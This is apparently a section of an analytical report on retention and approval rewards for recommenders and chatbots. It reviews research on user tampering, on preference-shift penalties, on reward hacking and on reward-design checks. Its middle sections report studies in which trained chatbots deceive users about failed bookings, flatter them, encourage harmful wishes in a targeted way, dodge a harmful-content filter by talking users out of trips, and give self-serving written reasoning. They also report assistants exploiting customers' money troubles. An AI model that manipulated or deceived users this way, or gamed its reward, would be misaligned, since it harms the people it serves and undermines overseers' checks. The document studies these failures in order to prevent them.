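The experiments support some uses of retention much better than others. Return visits are good evidence of endorsement when a customer opens the product deliberately, can judge afterwards whether it worked, and could easily have used another product. The ChatGPT user who returns with a second spreadsheet meets these conditions, because she has a specific task and can check the totals herself.

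If a user returns to a chatbot every night to discuss the same quarrel with her sister, her visits are much weaker evidence that she endorses her use. She can't easily check the advice, and the experiments on flattery suggest that she will trust the chatbot more for taking her side. Her attachment may also have grown while her enjoyment declined, as happened with some of Kirk and colleagues' participants. Waiting longer before counting a return helps to exclude visits made on a brief impulse, but not those driven by a habit or an attachment that lasts for months.

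Retention can also fall because a product has worked. If a user follows a chatbot's good advice and makes up with her sister, she no longer has a quarrel to discuss with it. A retention reward therefore gives that chatbot a lower score than one that kept the quarrel going.

People can also become more interested in returning to a product that has not improved. In the trial of companion chatbots, extra warmth made people more interested in coming back to AI for company, but it did not make the chatbot more helpful or its users healthier. A company that saw a similar rise in its return rate could reasonably believe it had built a better product.

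## Simulations in which a policy learns to change or exploit its users

In the trial of companion chatbots, Kirk and colleagues decided how warm each chatbot would be. A policy trained on return visits could learn such a setting without anybody choosing it, if the setting changed people in a way that made them return. Testing this on real customers would be expensive and hard to justify, so researchers have mostly used simulated ones.

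### Why it can pay to change a customer

Suppose the audiobook service recommends one book a week, and the reward is 1 for each week the subscriber comes back to listen. She prefers history, so a history book brings her back with probability 0.6 and a thriller with probability 0.5. But a thriller also changes her taste. In the week after a thriller, another thriller brings her back with probability 0.8 and a history book with probability 0.4.

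| Week one | Week two | Expected visits | Value by her original taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | History | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| History | Thriller | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Thriller | History | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Thriller | Thriller | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 1.0 |

A contextual bandit compares 0.6 with 0.5 and recommends history in both weeks, for 1.2 expected visits. A policy that plans over both weeks assigns a value of 0.5 + 0.8γ to starting with the thriller and 0.6 + 0.6γ to starting with history, where γ is the discount factor. The thriller has the higher value whenever γ is above 0.5, and the policies for the banks and for Kuaishou used 0.9 and 0.95. The planning policy can learn to start with the thriller without any concept of taste, using only records in which people who received a thriller came back more often the week after.

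The bandit can still adapt to a change that has already happened. If it recommends a thriller in week one as an experiment, thrillers become the better choice in week two, and it keeps recommending them.

Two thrillers earn the highest reward of any plan in the table, but they are the worst plan by her original taste. This doesn't show that she is worse off, because she may be delighted to have discovered thrillers.

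### News readers pushed towards their own side

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" to mean a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions as part of a policy for raising long-term engagement. They analyse it with a causal influence diagram, whose arrows show causal links among the system's decisions, its rewards and other variables.

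In their diagram, a recommendation changes the recorded state, such as the user's recent clicks, and the state determines the reward. Designers intend the system to earn its reward this way. But there is another route:

recommendation → user's hidden interests → later clicks → later reward

The diagram has to include users' hidden interests because records of behaviour don't show them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends appear in the photos. The system has identical records for both, yet Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics.

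A system may gain by influencing any variable that lies on a path from its decision to its reward. This is called an instrumental control incentive. Kasirzadeh and Evans call tampering "learnable" if influencing the user's interests can raise the reward. They say that a trained policy "exploits" tampering if at least one of its recommendations would have been different if recommendations didn't affect interests. The audiobook policy that starts with a thriller meets this definition, because it would have started with history if the user's tastes were fixed.

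They then tested whether a policy would learn to do this. Their simulated recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward of 1 for every click. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other. Each time she sees a right-wing article, her chance of clicking on left-wing ones tends to grow, up to a limit of 75%. Right-wing users react to left-wing articles in the same way. This rule simplifies a 2018 finding by Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised.

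Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from this user if her interests stayed the same. Suppose that showing her eight right-wing articles were enough to raise her chance of clicking a left-wing one to 75%. Those eight would get only 0.8 clicks, but the other 22 articles, all left-wing, would then get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

Through Q-learning, the policy learned a three-phase plan for left-wing users. It spent most of the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to left-wing and centrist articles, then showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter and mostly left-wing ones in the second half. For right-wing users, it swapped left and right. The centrist user, whom the simulation doesn't polarise, got articles that matched her interests. The same three phases appeared with users who were not part of the policy's training.

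A much simpler policy earned a similar reward. It chose articles at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with the source that had done best. Some of its random choices would have polarised users by accident, which may explain part of its success. Tampering therefore seems to have added little to the recommender's reward, though repeated training runs kept producing it. This suggests that ruling out tampering would have reduced the reward only slightly in this setting.

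Kasirzadeh and Evans doubt that existing remedies would work. Most come from research on systems that interfere with the calculation of their own reward, and assume that whatever needs protecting has no effect on what the system observes. In recommendation, the user's interests need protecting, but they drive the clicks that the system observes, and without clicks it has nothing to learn from.

Another proposal is to estimate the user's preferences at the start, freeze the estimate, and reward the system for the clicks that the frozen estimate predicts. The system then gains nothing by changing her preferences. But if she becomes interested in politics for her own reasons, the service will keep recommending articles based on her old interests. Kasirzadeh and Evans instead suggest, but haven't tested, combining several models and using reinforcement learning only in those that represent other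 parties, such as content creators.

### Estimating a shift before release

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, try to predict how a new policy would change its users, so that a company can reject or retrain the policy before release. They start with records of the lists users saw and the items they chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from her history. A fixed formula, the choice model, turns these preferences into a probability for each item on the next list, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities predict users' actual choices well.

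The researchers let the new policy pick a list. They then simulate the user's choice, add it to her history and estimate her preferences again. They repeat this many times to forecast how her preferences would probably change.

Carroll and colleagues don't try to say which changes are good. They name some "safe shifts" that they trust not to be very harmful, and treat large departures from these as a warning. The crudest safe shift is no change at all. Another is the change that would occur if a recommender picked items at random, which they call the natural shift because it approximates having no recommender. They measure the departure by valuing the same items twice:

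departure = value of chosen items under the user's actual preferences − value of the same items under the safe preferences

With no change as the safe shift, the difference is 1.3 − 1.0, or 0.3, for the two thrillers and zero for the two history books. The penalised policy trains on the equally weighted sum of engagement under the user's actual, initial and natural preferences.

The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose tastes are points on a circle. All users start with tastes near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 and 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Users also drift towards tastes that they expect the system to satisfy. The table gives the results for policies trained and scored with full knowledge of how the simulated users change.

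| Policy | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by natural tastes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| One-step, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy moved users into one small region of the circle. It had the highest engagement, but the items users chose had no value when judged by their initial tastes. The one-step policy moved users the same way but less far, so a short horizon reduced the problem without removing it.

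With the penalty, the long-horizon policy kept users much closer to both safe shifts. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but a fall from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30%, which few companies would accept without pressure. The penalised policy's high sum is unsurprising, because it was trained to maximise that sum. The result shows that the penalty works as designed, but not whether staying near these safe shifts is good for people.

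A real company wouldn't know how its users change, so the researchers repeated the test using only their learned model of the users. The model ranked the long-horizon policies correctly but scored the unpenalised one at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36. A company could use such a model to choose between two policies, but a company that released any policy scoring above 7 would have released this one.

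The method also depends on the choice model, which someone has to specify. A moderately wrong model did little damage in the simulation. Real preferences depend on beliefs about the world as well as on what the recommender is likely to show next, and Carroll and colleagues expect that learning how these preferences change could take far more data.

### Chatbots trained on simulated approval

A policy can also exploit a weakness the user already has. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots to win approval from simulated users, some of whom approved of things that were bad for them.

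The simulation started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each conversation from the user's point of view. In each round, the best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. Training then made replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. This imitates how a company could train on real thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT's reward in April 2025.

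There were four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in all. In one, users discussed personal problems as they might with a therapist. In another, they asked the chatbot to book travel, but the booking tool always failed and users couldn't see this. The other two involved political questions and advice on whether to try something harmful for the first time.

Within a few rounds, the chatbots learned to encourage harmful wishes, claim that failed bookings had gone through, leave out the risks of harmful actions, and agree with users' political views, however extreme. Larger models from another family, Gemma 2, learned similar behaviour.

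In these first tests, every user was willing to reward bad conduct. That is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues then made most users in that setting approve of sound advice. The background notes implied that the susceptible users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the rest were independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful wishes and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

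To see why training favours this, suppose that 98% of users rate sound advice 8 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other 2% rate sound advice 5 and harmful encouragement 9.

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.94 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the susceptible 2% only | 8.02 |

Treating every user badly would greatly lower the average, so a policy can improve on sound advice only by telling the two groups apart. The improvement is just 0.08 points, which a live test could easily miss.

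In their summary for a general audience, also titled *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, the researchers argue that the number of susceptible users probably matters more than their share. For example, a language model can learn facts about Paris even though very little of its training text is about Paris. If that is right, a service with many users is more exposed than a small one with the same share of susceptible users.

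Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up three quarters of it. They did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, which made it look safer than it was. Chatbots trained with a user population in which 2% were susceptible scored no worse on these tests than the original model, presumably because the test questions don't contain the cues that trigger the bad behaviour.

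The other remedy was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped, but in the therapy setting the chatbot still learned from the conversations that remained, even though the filter recognised most of the harmful ones. Mildly encouraging replies got past the filter and earned better ratings than neutral ones, and the chatbot extended the pattern to extremes. Removing every harmful example may therefore not be enough if users consistently prefer the slightly worse of two acceptable replies.

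In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings. The chatbot instead learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. The filter did not flag this as harmful, and a customer would find it harder to notice than a missing ticket.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning wouldn't have been a reliable check either. When Williams and colleagues asked it to reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as being in the user's interest, even though its training had never involved written reasoning.

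### How well the simulations match real customers

In each of these simulations, the researchers built in the weakness that training then found. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarisation rule, Carroll and colleagues made some tastes easier to serve, and Williams and colleagues told some simulated users to reward bad advice. The experiments therefore show that ordinary training can find such a weakness, but not how common such weaknesses are. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) built another simulation, in which the designer deliberately rewards changes in political opinion. He says he doesn't aim to prove that such manipulation is happening now.

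Williams and colleagues argue that a policy can learn to exploit users even if only a few are susceptible, and it is hard to believe that none are. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, real people preferred flattering replies. Williams and colleagues also cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which real people, though not customers, judged language models' answers to factual and coding questions. The study found that training on human approval can lead models to mislead their judges.

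Susceptibility probably varies within each person, however, rather than being confined to a fixed group of gullible users. *When LLMs Manipulate* (2026) finds that it changes with the wording and the situation, that appeals to authority and emotion have the strongest effects, and that some effects last at least a week. Somebody who is usually sceptical may be susceptible on a bad night, so more people are at risk than a figure like 2% suggests. But a passing state leaves fewer clues in a customer's records than a permanent trait, so it is harder for a policy to exploit unless the customer mentions it.

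In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models the role of a company's website assistant and secretly told them to promote an option they would not otherwise have recommended. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund every time when it had no secret goal, but when told to promote the voucher, it cited her lack of money as a reason to take it.

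Fourteen of the models promoted the company's option, and twelve used the customer's distress or money troubles to do so. Among the nine open-source models, saying that money was tight raised the exploitation rate by 10.4 percentage points more than saying that money was no problem. Customers who said they knew little about the subject were exploited slightly less than knowledgeable ones. GPT-6.1-sol almost never promoted the company's option.

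The study shows that most of the models could already use what a customer disclosed against her, so training would only have to make them do it more often. It doesn't show that a reward would teach this behaviour, because these assistants were following an instruction. Jiang and colleagues also found that language models without special training were poor at recognising exploitative replies, with an average accuracy of 62% at best. Models trained for the task reached 79%. That may help explain why the filter in the booking experiment missed so much.

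One simulation study used scripted messages in place of real customers, but it cites an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which people took advice from GPT-4o with a hidden objective. The participants' odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, and they still rated the adviser as helpful.

Real people can also resist being influenced. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models users who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their opinions. Under some conditions, recommendations eventually stop affecting their opinions directly, and the users are better off despite consuming less. But users have to notice the influence to resist it, and in the booking experiment the less noticeable tactic survived.

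Approval also differs from retention. A customer who is falsely told that she has a ticket may press thumbs-up, then learn at the airport that she has none and never use the service again. Rewarding the chatbot when she returns could discourage that lie, if training connected the lie with her leaving the service. It would do less to discourage the chatbot from talking her out of the trip, because she may never find out that the booking failed. When a chatbot encourages something the user already wants, rewards for approval and retention may well favour the same behaviour, as the experiments on flattery suggest.

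Many real policies are also more limited than the simulated ones. Kuaishou's policy can only adjust eight ranking weights, and many marketers use bandits that don't plan, so there is good reason to doubt that either would carry out the three-phase plan for polarising news readers. These limits are less reassuring about chatbots, because in Williams and colleagues' experiments the freedom to write almost anything seems to have mattered more than planning ahead. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became unstable and the results were not much more harmful.

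Field evidence is difficult to interpret because the policy and the customer both change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) analyses a field experiment in which a temporary change to a feed altered what users saw afterwards. It attributes this to the recommender learning from users' responses. If the system underestimates a user's interest in a subject, it rarely shows her that subject, so she has few chances to correct the mistake. When an intervention shows her more of the subject, she responds, and the feed changes permanently. An observer would see her start reading about a new subject after the system promoted it, and could easily conclude that the system had changed her taste, even though she may have liked the subject all along.

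### Removing the reward for changing people

Under Carroll and colleagues' penalty, a policy that changes users can still score highest if the change raises the reward enough. Suppose the audiobook service scores each plan by adding its actual reward to the reward it would earn if the subscriber kept her original taste. The history plan scores 1.2 + 1.2 = 2.4 and the thriller plan scores 1.3 + 1.0 = 2.3, so the service would choose history. But if the first thriller made her so keen that a second one brought her back with probability 0.95, the thriller plan would score 2.45 and the service would choose it instead.

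*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes giving the policy no credit for reward that comes through a change in the user. In the diagram, this means cutting the arrows from the recommendation to the user's interests and training the policy on the reward that comes through the remaining paths. In practice, the designers calculate each action's reward as if the user's interests had developed as they would have under a default action. The thriller plan then scores 1.0 however keen the subscriber becomes, and the history plan scores 1.2.

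A policy trained this way can still respond to changes that it had no reason to cause. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with a robot fetching an ice cream. The long route earns 1 because the ice cream melts. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing on it, next to a river. Ordinary training teaches the robot to push the person into the river. If the designers instead calculate the reward as though the person will stay on the path whatever the robot does, pushing gains nothing and the robot goes the long way, but it still takes the short route if the person falls in by accident. Similarly, the audiobook service could recommend thrillers to a subscriber who had come to love them through a friend, whereas relying on a preference estimate frozen when she joined would prevent this.

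The method removes the incentive to change users, but a system can still change them by accident, so the method is safe only where accidental influence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on a simulated news service whose users become more interested in whatever they see. Users' tastes drifted more slowly than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. Some drift occurred even when the service chose topics at random.

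It is also hard to apply outside a simulation. Beyond a single step, a company can't determine from experiments on users how much of a later reward came through changed tastes, even if it assigns recommendations at random, because an early recommendation affects later visits both through those tastes and in other ways. The company therefore needs a model of how its users change, and such a model is open to errors like the one that gave a bad policy a score of 7.17.

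The hardest decision is which parts of a person to protect from influence. Farquhar and colleagues call something "delicate" if it is easy to manipulate and hard to write a good reward for. In their news service, they treated tastes as delicate but let the system influence loyalty, meaning how often each kind of user comes back. They assumed that building loyalty through good service is fine. For a retention reward, that assumption leaves out most of the problem, because habit and emotional dependence also bring users back. The designers of a companion chatbot would have to treat attachment as delicate and find a way to measure it separately from satisfaction.

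Designers can also protect too much. A language course is supposed to change what its students can understand and enjoy. If its designers treated every new interest as delicate, the policy would get no credit when a student kept her subscription because she had come to love French films.

As a compromise, *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences, both in total and at any one step, compared with a baseline policy. It accepts that the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development. This limit would allow gradual but not sudden change, but it can't distinguish a growing love of French films from a growing need for nightly reassurance if both shift a person's preferences equally far.

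The student signed up to be changed, whereas a subscriber who joined for the history books did not ask to be given a taste for thrillers.

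## Checking a retention reward before training

A company can find many faults in a reward by working through examples on paper, before it trains anything. Suppose the audiobook service launches a free app, funded by advertising, and wants listeners to come back sooner. Its engineers propose a reward modelled on Kuaishou's return times:

cost of a session = actual gap until the next session / predicted gap, up to a maximum of 3

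Training minimises the sum of these costs, discounted by a factor of 0.95 per session. If the predicted gap is 20 hours, returning after 10 hours has a cost of 0.5 and returning after a week has a cost of 3. The examples keep the predictions fixed to simplify the arithmetic, though a real service would update them as listeners' habits changed.

The engineers can check this reward in four steps. They compare whole customer histories, review the actions available to the policy, look for what the reward leaves out, and write down their choices.

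### Comparing customer histories

People can often agree on which of two whole histories is better, even when it is hard to say what score a single session deserves. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) turn this into a test in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The designer picks two histories that almost everyone would rank the same way, adds up the reward for each and checks whether the totals give the same ranking. The researchers compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with one that stays parked. Of the nine published reward functions for which they could calculate totals, seven gave the crash the higher total.

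In the listening app, if each of a listener's sessions has a cost of c, the total discounted cost is c + 0.95c + 0.95²c + … = 20c. The table compares five histories.

| History | Cost per session | Total if the sum stops when she quits | Total if quitting costs 3 at every later step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady: returns when predicted | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Delighted: returns twice as soon and is glad | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
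| Compulsive: returns twice as soon and wishes she didn't | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Satisfied: finds what she wants and needs to visit half as often | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Quits after one session | 3 | 3 | 60 |

If the sum stops when a listener quits, quitting has the lowest cost in the table, so a policy could improve its score by driving people away. This is true however long a listener has used the app, because a steady listener always has 20 points of future cost, and quitting replaces them with 3. For her cost to be lower than a quitter's, she would have to return within three hours every time instead of the predicted 20 hours.

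The loophole depends on the discount factor. At 0.6, a steady listener has a total cost of 2.5, so quitting, which has a cost of 3, is worse. Quitting becomes better once the factor exceeds two thirds. Engineers often choose the factor by trying several values, and Cai and colleagues report that 0.95 outperformed other values in their system. An engineer at the audiobook service who raised it from 0.6 to 0.95 because training went better would reverse the ranking without changing the cost formula.

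Knox and colleagues treat an incomplete description of the problem as a warning sign. Only one of the ten papers they studied most closely fully stated its reward, its discount factor, its time step and the conditions that end the sum. Here the fault is in the ending conditions. The service can fix this by adding a 3-point penalty for every 60 hours without a visit, which raises the total penalty for quitting to 60, the highest in the table.

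The example shows that designers of a similar reward need to specify how training treats users who never return. Cai and colleagues don't say how their training treats these users, so the example is not a finding about Kuaishou's system.

The repaired reward still ranks the compulsive listener above the steady one. It also gives the compulsive and delighted listeners the same total, because their gaps are identical. Any formula that uses only the gaps gives them the same total, whatever the maximum, discount factor or penalty for quitting, so the service needs other information to tell them apart.

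A related test measures how much risk a reward tolerates. Suppose a new feature would make a steady listener compulsive with probability p and otherwise drive her away for good. Under the repaired reward, the feature breaks even when

10p + 60(1 − p) = 20

which gives p = 0.8. The policy would therefore gain from losing almost a fifth of its steady listeners, provided the rest became compulsive. Knox and colleagues ran the same kind of calculation on the nine driving rewards. Even the most cautious would have approved a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17.

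The engineers should run these comparisons on the whole reward they intend to use, including any terms added to help the policy learn. Kuaishou added watch time for this purpose. Knox and colleagues would call this reward shaping, which means rewarding behaviour that seems likely to lead to the goal. They found shaping in 13 of the 19 driving papers they reviewed. None of the eight such papers they examined closely explicitly separated the shaping from the real objective. If compulsive listeners also listen for longer, adding watch time to the app's reward would increase their lead over steady listeners.

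*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people can't do such checks by hand in domains as complicated as driving, and calls for automatic ones. The objection applies here too, because five histories are a tiny sample. The service could generate thousands by computer and search for surprising rankings, but somebody would still have to judge which of two histories was better.

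### Reviewing the actions

Comparing histories shows which outcomes earn more reward, but not how a policy could produce them. The engineers should therefore list every action the policy can take and ask how each might bring a listener back, whether by improving the service, making it harder to leave, forming a habit or creating emotional dependence.

| Action | How it could serve her | How else it could bring her back | Decision |
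|---|---|---|---|
| Order the titles on her screen | Shows a book she will enjoy | Favours serials that always break off at a cliffhanger | Keep, and track the share of serials |
| Send a reminder | Tells her a reserved book has arrived | Reaches her when she finds it hardest to ignore | Let her choose the hour |
| Count consecutive days of listening | Supports a routine she wants | Makes her afraid of losing the count | Off unless she turns it on |
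| Reply when she tells the app's chatbot goodnight | Wishes her goodnight | Hints at a secret or sounds hurt | Use a fixed reply |
| Choose the account deletion page | Little benefit | Makes leaving difficult | Remove from the policy |

Removing an action is more reliable than penalising it, because the policy can't learn to use an action it doesn't have. But removal also prevents any good use of that action. For example, a policy that can't choose when to send reminders may miss the hour when a listener would have welcomed one.

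When the engineers are unsure about an action, they can use another test from Knox and colleagues, which is usually meant for investigating bad behaviour in a trained policy. They take a history that contains the behaviour, edit it as little as possible to remove the behaviour, and compare the total rewards of the two versions. If the worse history has the higher total, the reward probably has a loophole.

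The service can check the reward on an invented history. Suppose a listener with a predicted gap of 20 hours gets a reminder late at night and returns after eight hours. She sleeps badly, and her next gap is 24 hours. If each gap is divided by the predicted 20 hours and the second is discounted by 0.95, the total penalty is 0.4 + 0.95 × 1.2, or 1.54. Without the reminder, both gaps would have been 20 hours, and the penalty would have been 1.95. The reward therefore favours the reminder, even counting her longer absence afterwards.

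An action review works best when the list of actions is short. Nobody can list every reply a chatbot might write, so reviewers have to work with types of reply, such as responses to a goodbye. They will also miss tactics they haven't thought of. For example, few reviewers of the simulated travel assistant would have asked whether it might talk customers out of their trips.

### Adding what the reward leaves out

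If a reward leaves out an outcome, training takes no account of that outcome except where it affects something the reward measures. The listening app's reward omits sleep, regret and whatever else the listener could have done with her time. The service can add a constraint, a penalty or a measure of welfare to account for these.

A constraint forbids an action outright, such as sending a reminder after nine in the evening. It applies however many return visits the reminder would bring, and an auditor can easily check it. But a policy may learn to send its reminders at 8.59, and a constraint covers only the problems its designers foresaw. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that constraints replace the difficulty of designing a reward with the difficulty of choosing constraints.

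A penalty allows trade-offs, but the service must choose its size. Suppose the compulsive listener has half her sessions after midnight, and the service adds a penalty of k points for each late session. Her total becomes 20 × (0.5 + 0.5k), so any k above 1 makes it higher than the steady listener's 20. If k is 1.5, her total is 25. But a nurse who works late shifts and gladly returns to her book after midnight every night would then have a total of 40. The policy would gain more by discouraging her than by helping the compulsive listener, because late listening is only a proxy for harm. Penalties on changes in taste, such as the one Carroll and colleagues tested, also require someone to judge which changes matter.

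To measure welfare more directly, the service could ask a random sample of listeners each month whether they regret the time they spent on the app. Suppose 60% of compulsive listeners say yes, compared with 10% of the steady and delighted ones. If the service adds twice the probability of regret to the cost of each session, the totals become 34 for compulsive listeners, 24 for steady ones and 14 for delighted ones. Of the three additions, only this one separates the compulsive listener from the delighted one by how they feel about their use. The nurse's total is also 14 if she is as unlikely as the delighted listener to regret her time on the app.

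The survey answers would arrive late and have the usual weaknesses. The service would also have to predict the answers of people it didn't ask, and a policy could exploit errors in those predictions. A sensible design would use constraints for actions that no gain in retention could justify, and a welfare term for harms that rules written in advance would miss. A penalty makes most sense when the service can measure the harm directly.

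### Recording the choices in a Reward Report

*Reward Reports* document design decisions, such as why the penalty for quitting is 3 points every 60 hours, so that someone who joins the team a year later can understand them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes writing these reports before deployment. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) sets out a template for reports that teams keep updating while the system is in use. The table gives the template's six parts, with possible entries for the listening app.

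| Part | What it records | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact | The audiobook service's app team |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures rewarded or used for tuning, the measures only monitored, and known failures | Rewards early returns and low regret; monitors regret among heavy listeners; once favoured quitting |
| Institutional interface | Who is affected, and how they can understand or contest decisions | Listeners can turn off personalised ranking |
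| Implementation | The reward formula, data and algorithm | Maximum of 3, discount of 0.95, regret weight of 2 |
| Evaluation | Tests, their results and how far to trust them | Totals for the five histories |
| System maintenance | When to review the report, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | Every three months, or if regret rises by two points |

The second part is especially useful for a retention system. In it, designers list the measures in the reward and any others they use to tune the system. A report on ChatGPT's April 2025 update, for instance, would have had to list both thumbs-up and thumbs-down data and return rates.

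Gilbert and colleagues include an example for MovieLens, a film recommendation site that researchers at the University of Minnesota have run since 1997. It ranks films by

0.9 × rank by predicted rating + 0.1 × rank by recent popularity

where popularity is the number of ratings a film received in the past ten days. The log shows that the site added popularity in version 4.0 and had previously ranked by predicted rating alone. The researchers monitor logins and monthly active users, but the report states that these "are not targets for optimization". MovieLens therefore treats retention as a sign of whether the site is working, and doesn't reward it. A university can do this more easily than a company that lives on advertising.

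Gilbert and colleagues give another example of how the log can help when something goes wrong, using a hypothetical traffic controller for self-driving cars at a California motorway exit. Officials notice that the controller behaves oddly around diesel vehicles, so they start monitoring diesel traffic, which then falls sharply at the exit. A month later, residents complain about diesel vehicles on their streets. The officials use the log to trace the diversion to the controller, whose reward left out those streets because nobody had thought to include them.

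How informative a Reward Report is depends on what the company discloses. The example report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, leaves blank the field on how the reward is measured and notes that Meta hadn't announced how often it would retrain the model. A complete report would make a bad reward easier to criticise, but a company could still use that reward.

### Why a good correlation is not enough

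Laidlaw and colleagues explain why a close link between quick returns and satisfaction in the service's records offers limited protection. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true goal under the base policy, which is the system or behaviour already in place. A reasonable proxy can still lead to reward hacking, which occurs if a policy trained on the proxy does worse on the true goal than the base policy did.

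One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of other vehicles. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed, which correlates with it when people drive normally. But a policy trained on speed learned to block the slip roads, so that cars already on the motorway could go faster while others waited indefinitely. It scored −57,380 on the true goal, compared with −2,280 for the base policy. The proxies also failed in their simulations of a pandemic, insulin treatment, a chatbot and a robot watering tomatoes.

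Something similar could happen at the listening app. Suppose its records cover 1,000 evenings. On 495, the listener hears a good book, returns soon and is glad she listened. On another 495, the book is poor, and she neither returns soon nor is glad. On the other ten, the app warns her that she is about to lose her streak, so she returns soon but isn't glad. The correlation between returning soon and being glad is 0.98.

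Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how the true goal can change:

change in true goal ≥ (1/r) × [change in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

Here r is the correlation under the old policy, and both changes are in standard deviations under that policy. χ² measures how much the new policy changes what happens to customers. To calculate it, the service takes each kind of evening and divides the square of its new share by its old share, then adds up the results and subtracts 1. The table shows the results for two possible new policies.

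| Policy | Good books | Poor books | Warnings | Returns soon | Glad | Lower limit on change in share glad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1% | 50.5% | 49.5% | – |
| Recommends better books | 60% | 39% | 1% | 61% | 60% | +8.6 points |
| Sends a warning every evening | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% | −50 points |

The limit guarantees that better books will make more listeners glad, but not that the warnings will, and in fact the warnings make everyone worse off. The proxy rises much further under the second policy, although the correlation in the old data is the same for both. The policies differ in that the second relies almost entirely on a kind of evening that used to be rare.

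To use this result, the service must know r, so it has to ask listeners whether they were glad. It also needs past examples of everything the new policy might do. If the app had never sent a warning before, the calculation would divide by zero and the guarantee wouldn't apply. Experiments that validate a surrogate, such as Spotify's forecast of later listening, have a similar limit because they cover only the changes the company tested.

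Laidlaw and colleagues use the result to design a penalty that keeps the new policy close to the old one. They find that measuring closeness by what happens to people works better than measuring it by the system's actions. In the insulin simulation, giving patients slightly less insulin at each step is a small change in the actions, but it eventually takes their blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The base policy scored −72,600, and training with a penalty on changed actions did no better, at −74,800. Penalising changes in both the actions and the patients' condition raised the score to −47,600. Similarly, a retention policy that makes each reminder slightly more persuasive might look harmless until the service checks how often people are listening several months later.

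The penalty is harder to use for retention. The researchers reported results for the penalty strength that gave the highest true score in each simulation, but a company can't choose the strength that way without measuring the true goal. Staying close to the old policy would also preserve its faults. If the app already keeps some people listening compulsively, a new version that does so equally often would not count as reward hacking.

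### Measuring the distance between rewards

The most common way to test a reward is to train a policy on it and watch what the policy does. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that good behaviour in such a test can be misleading. Suppose a listener would like her favourite series first, another book second and a warning about her count last, but the reward ranks the series first and the warning second. The policy offers her the series as long as it is available, which is what she wants. If the service loses the rights to the series, the policy shows her the warning instead of another book.

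Gleave and colleagues compare the reward functions themselves using a measure called EPIC. It first removes any shaping that cancels out over a whole history, because such hints don't affect which policy is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen set of situations, and converts it into a distance:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

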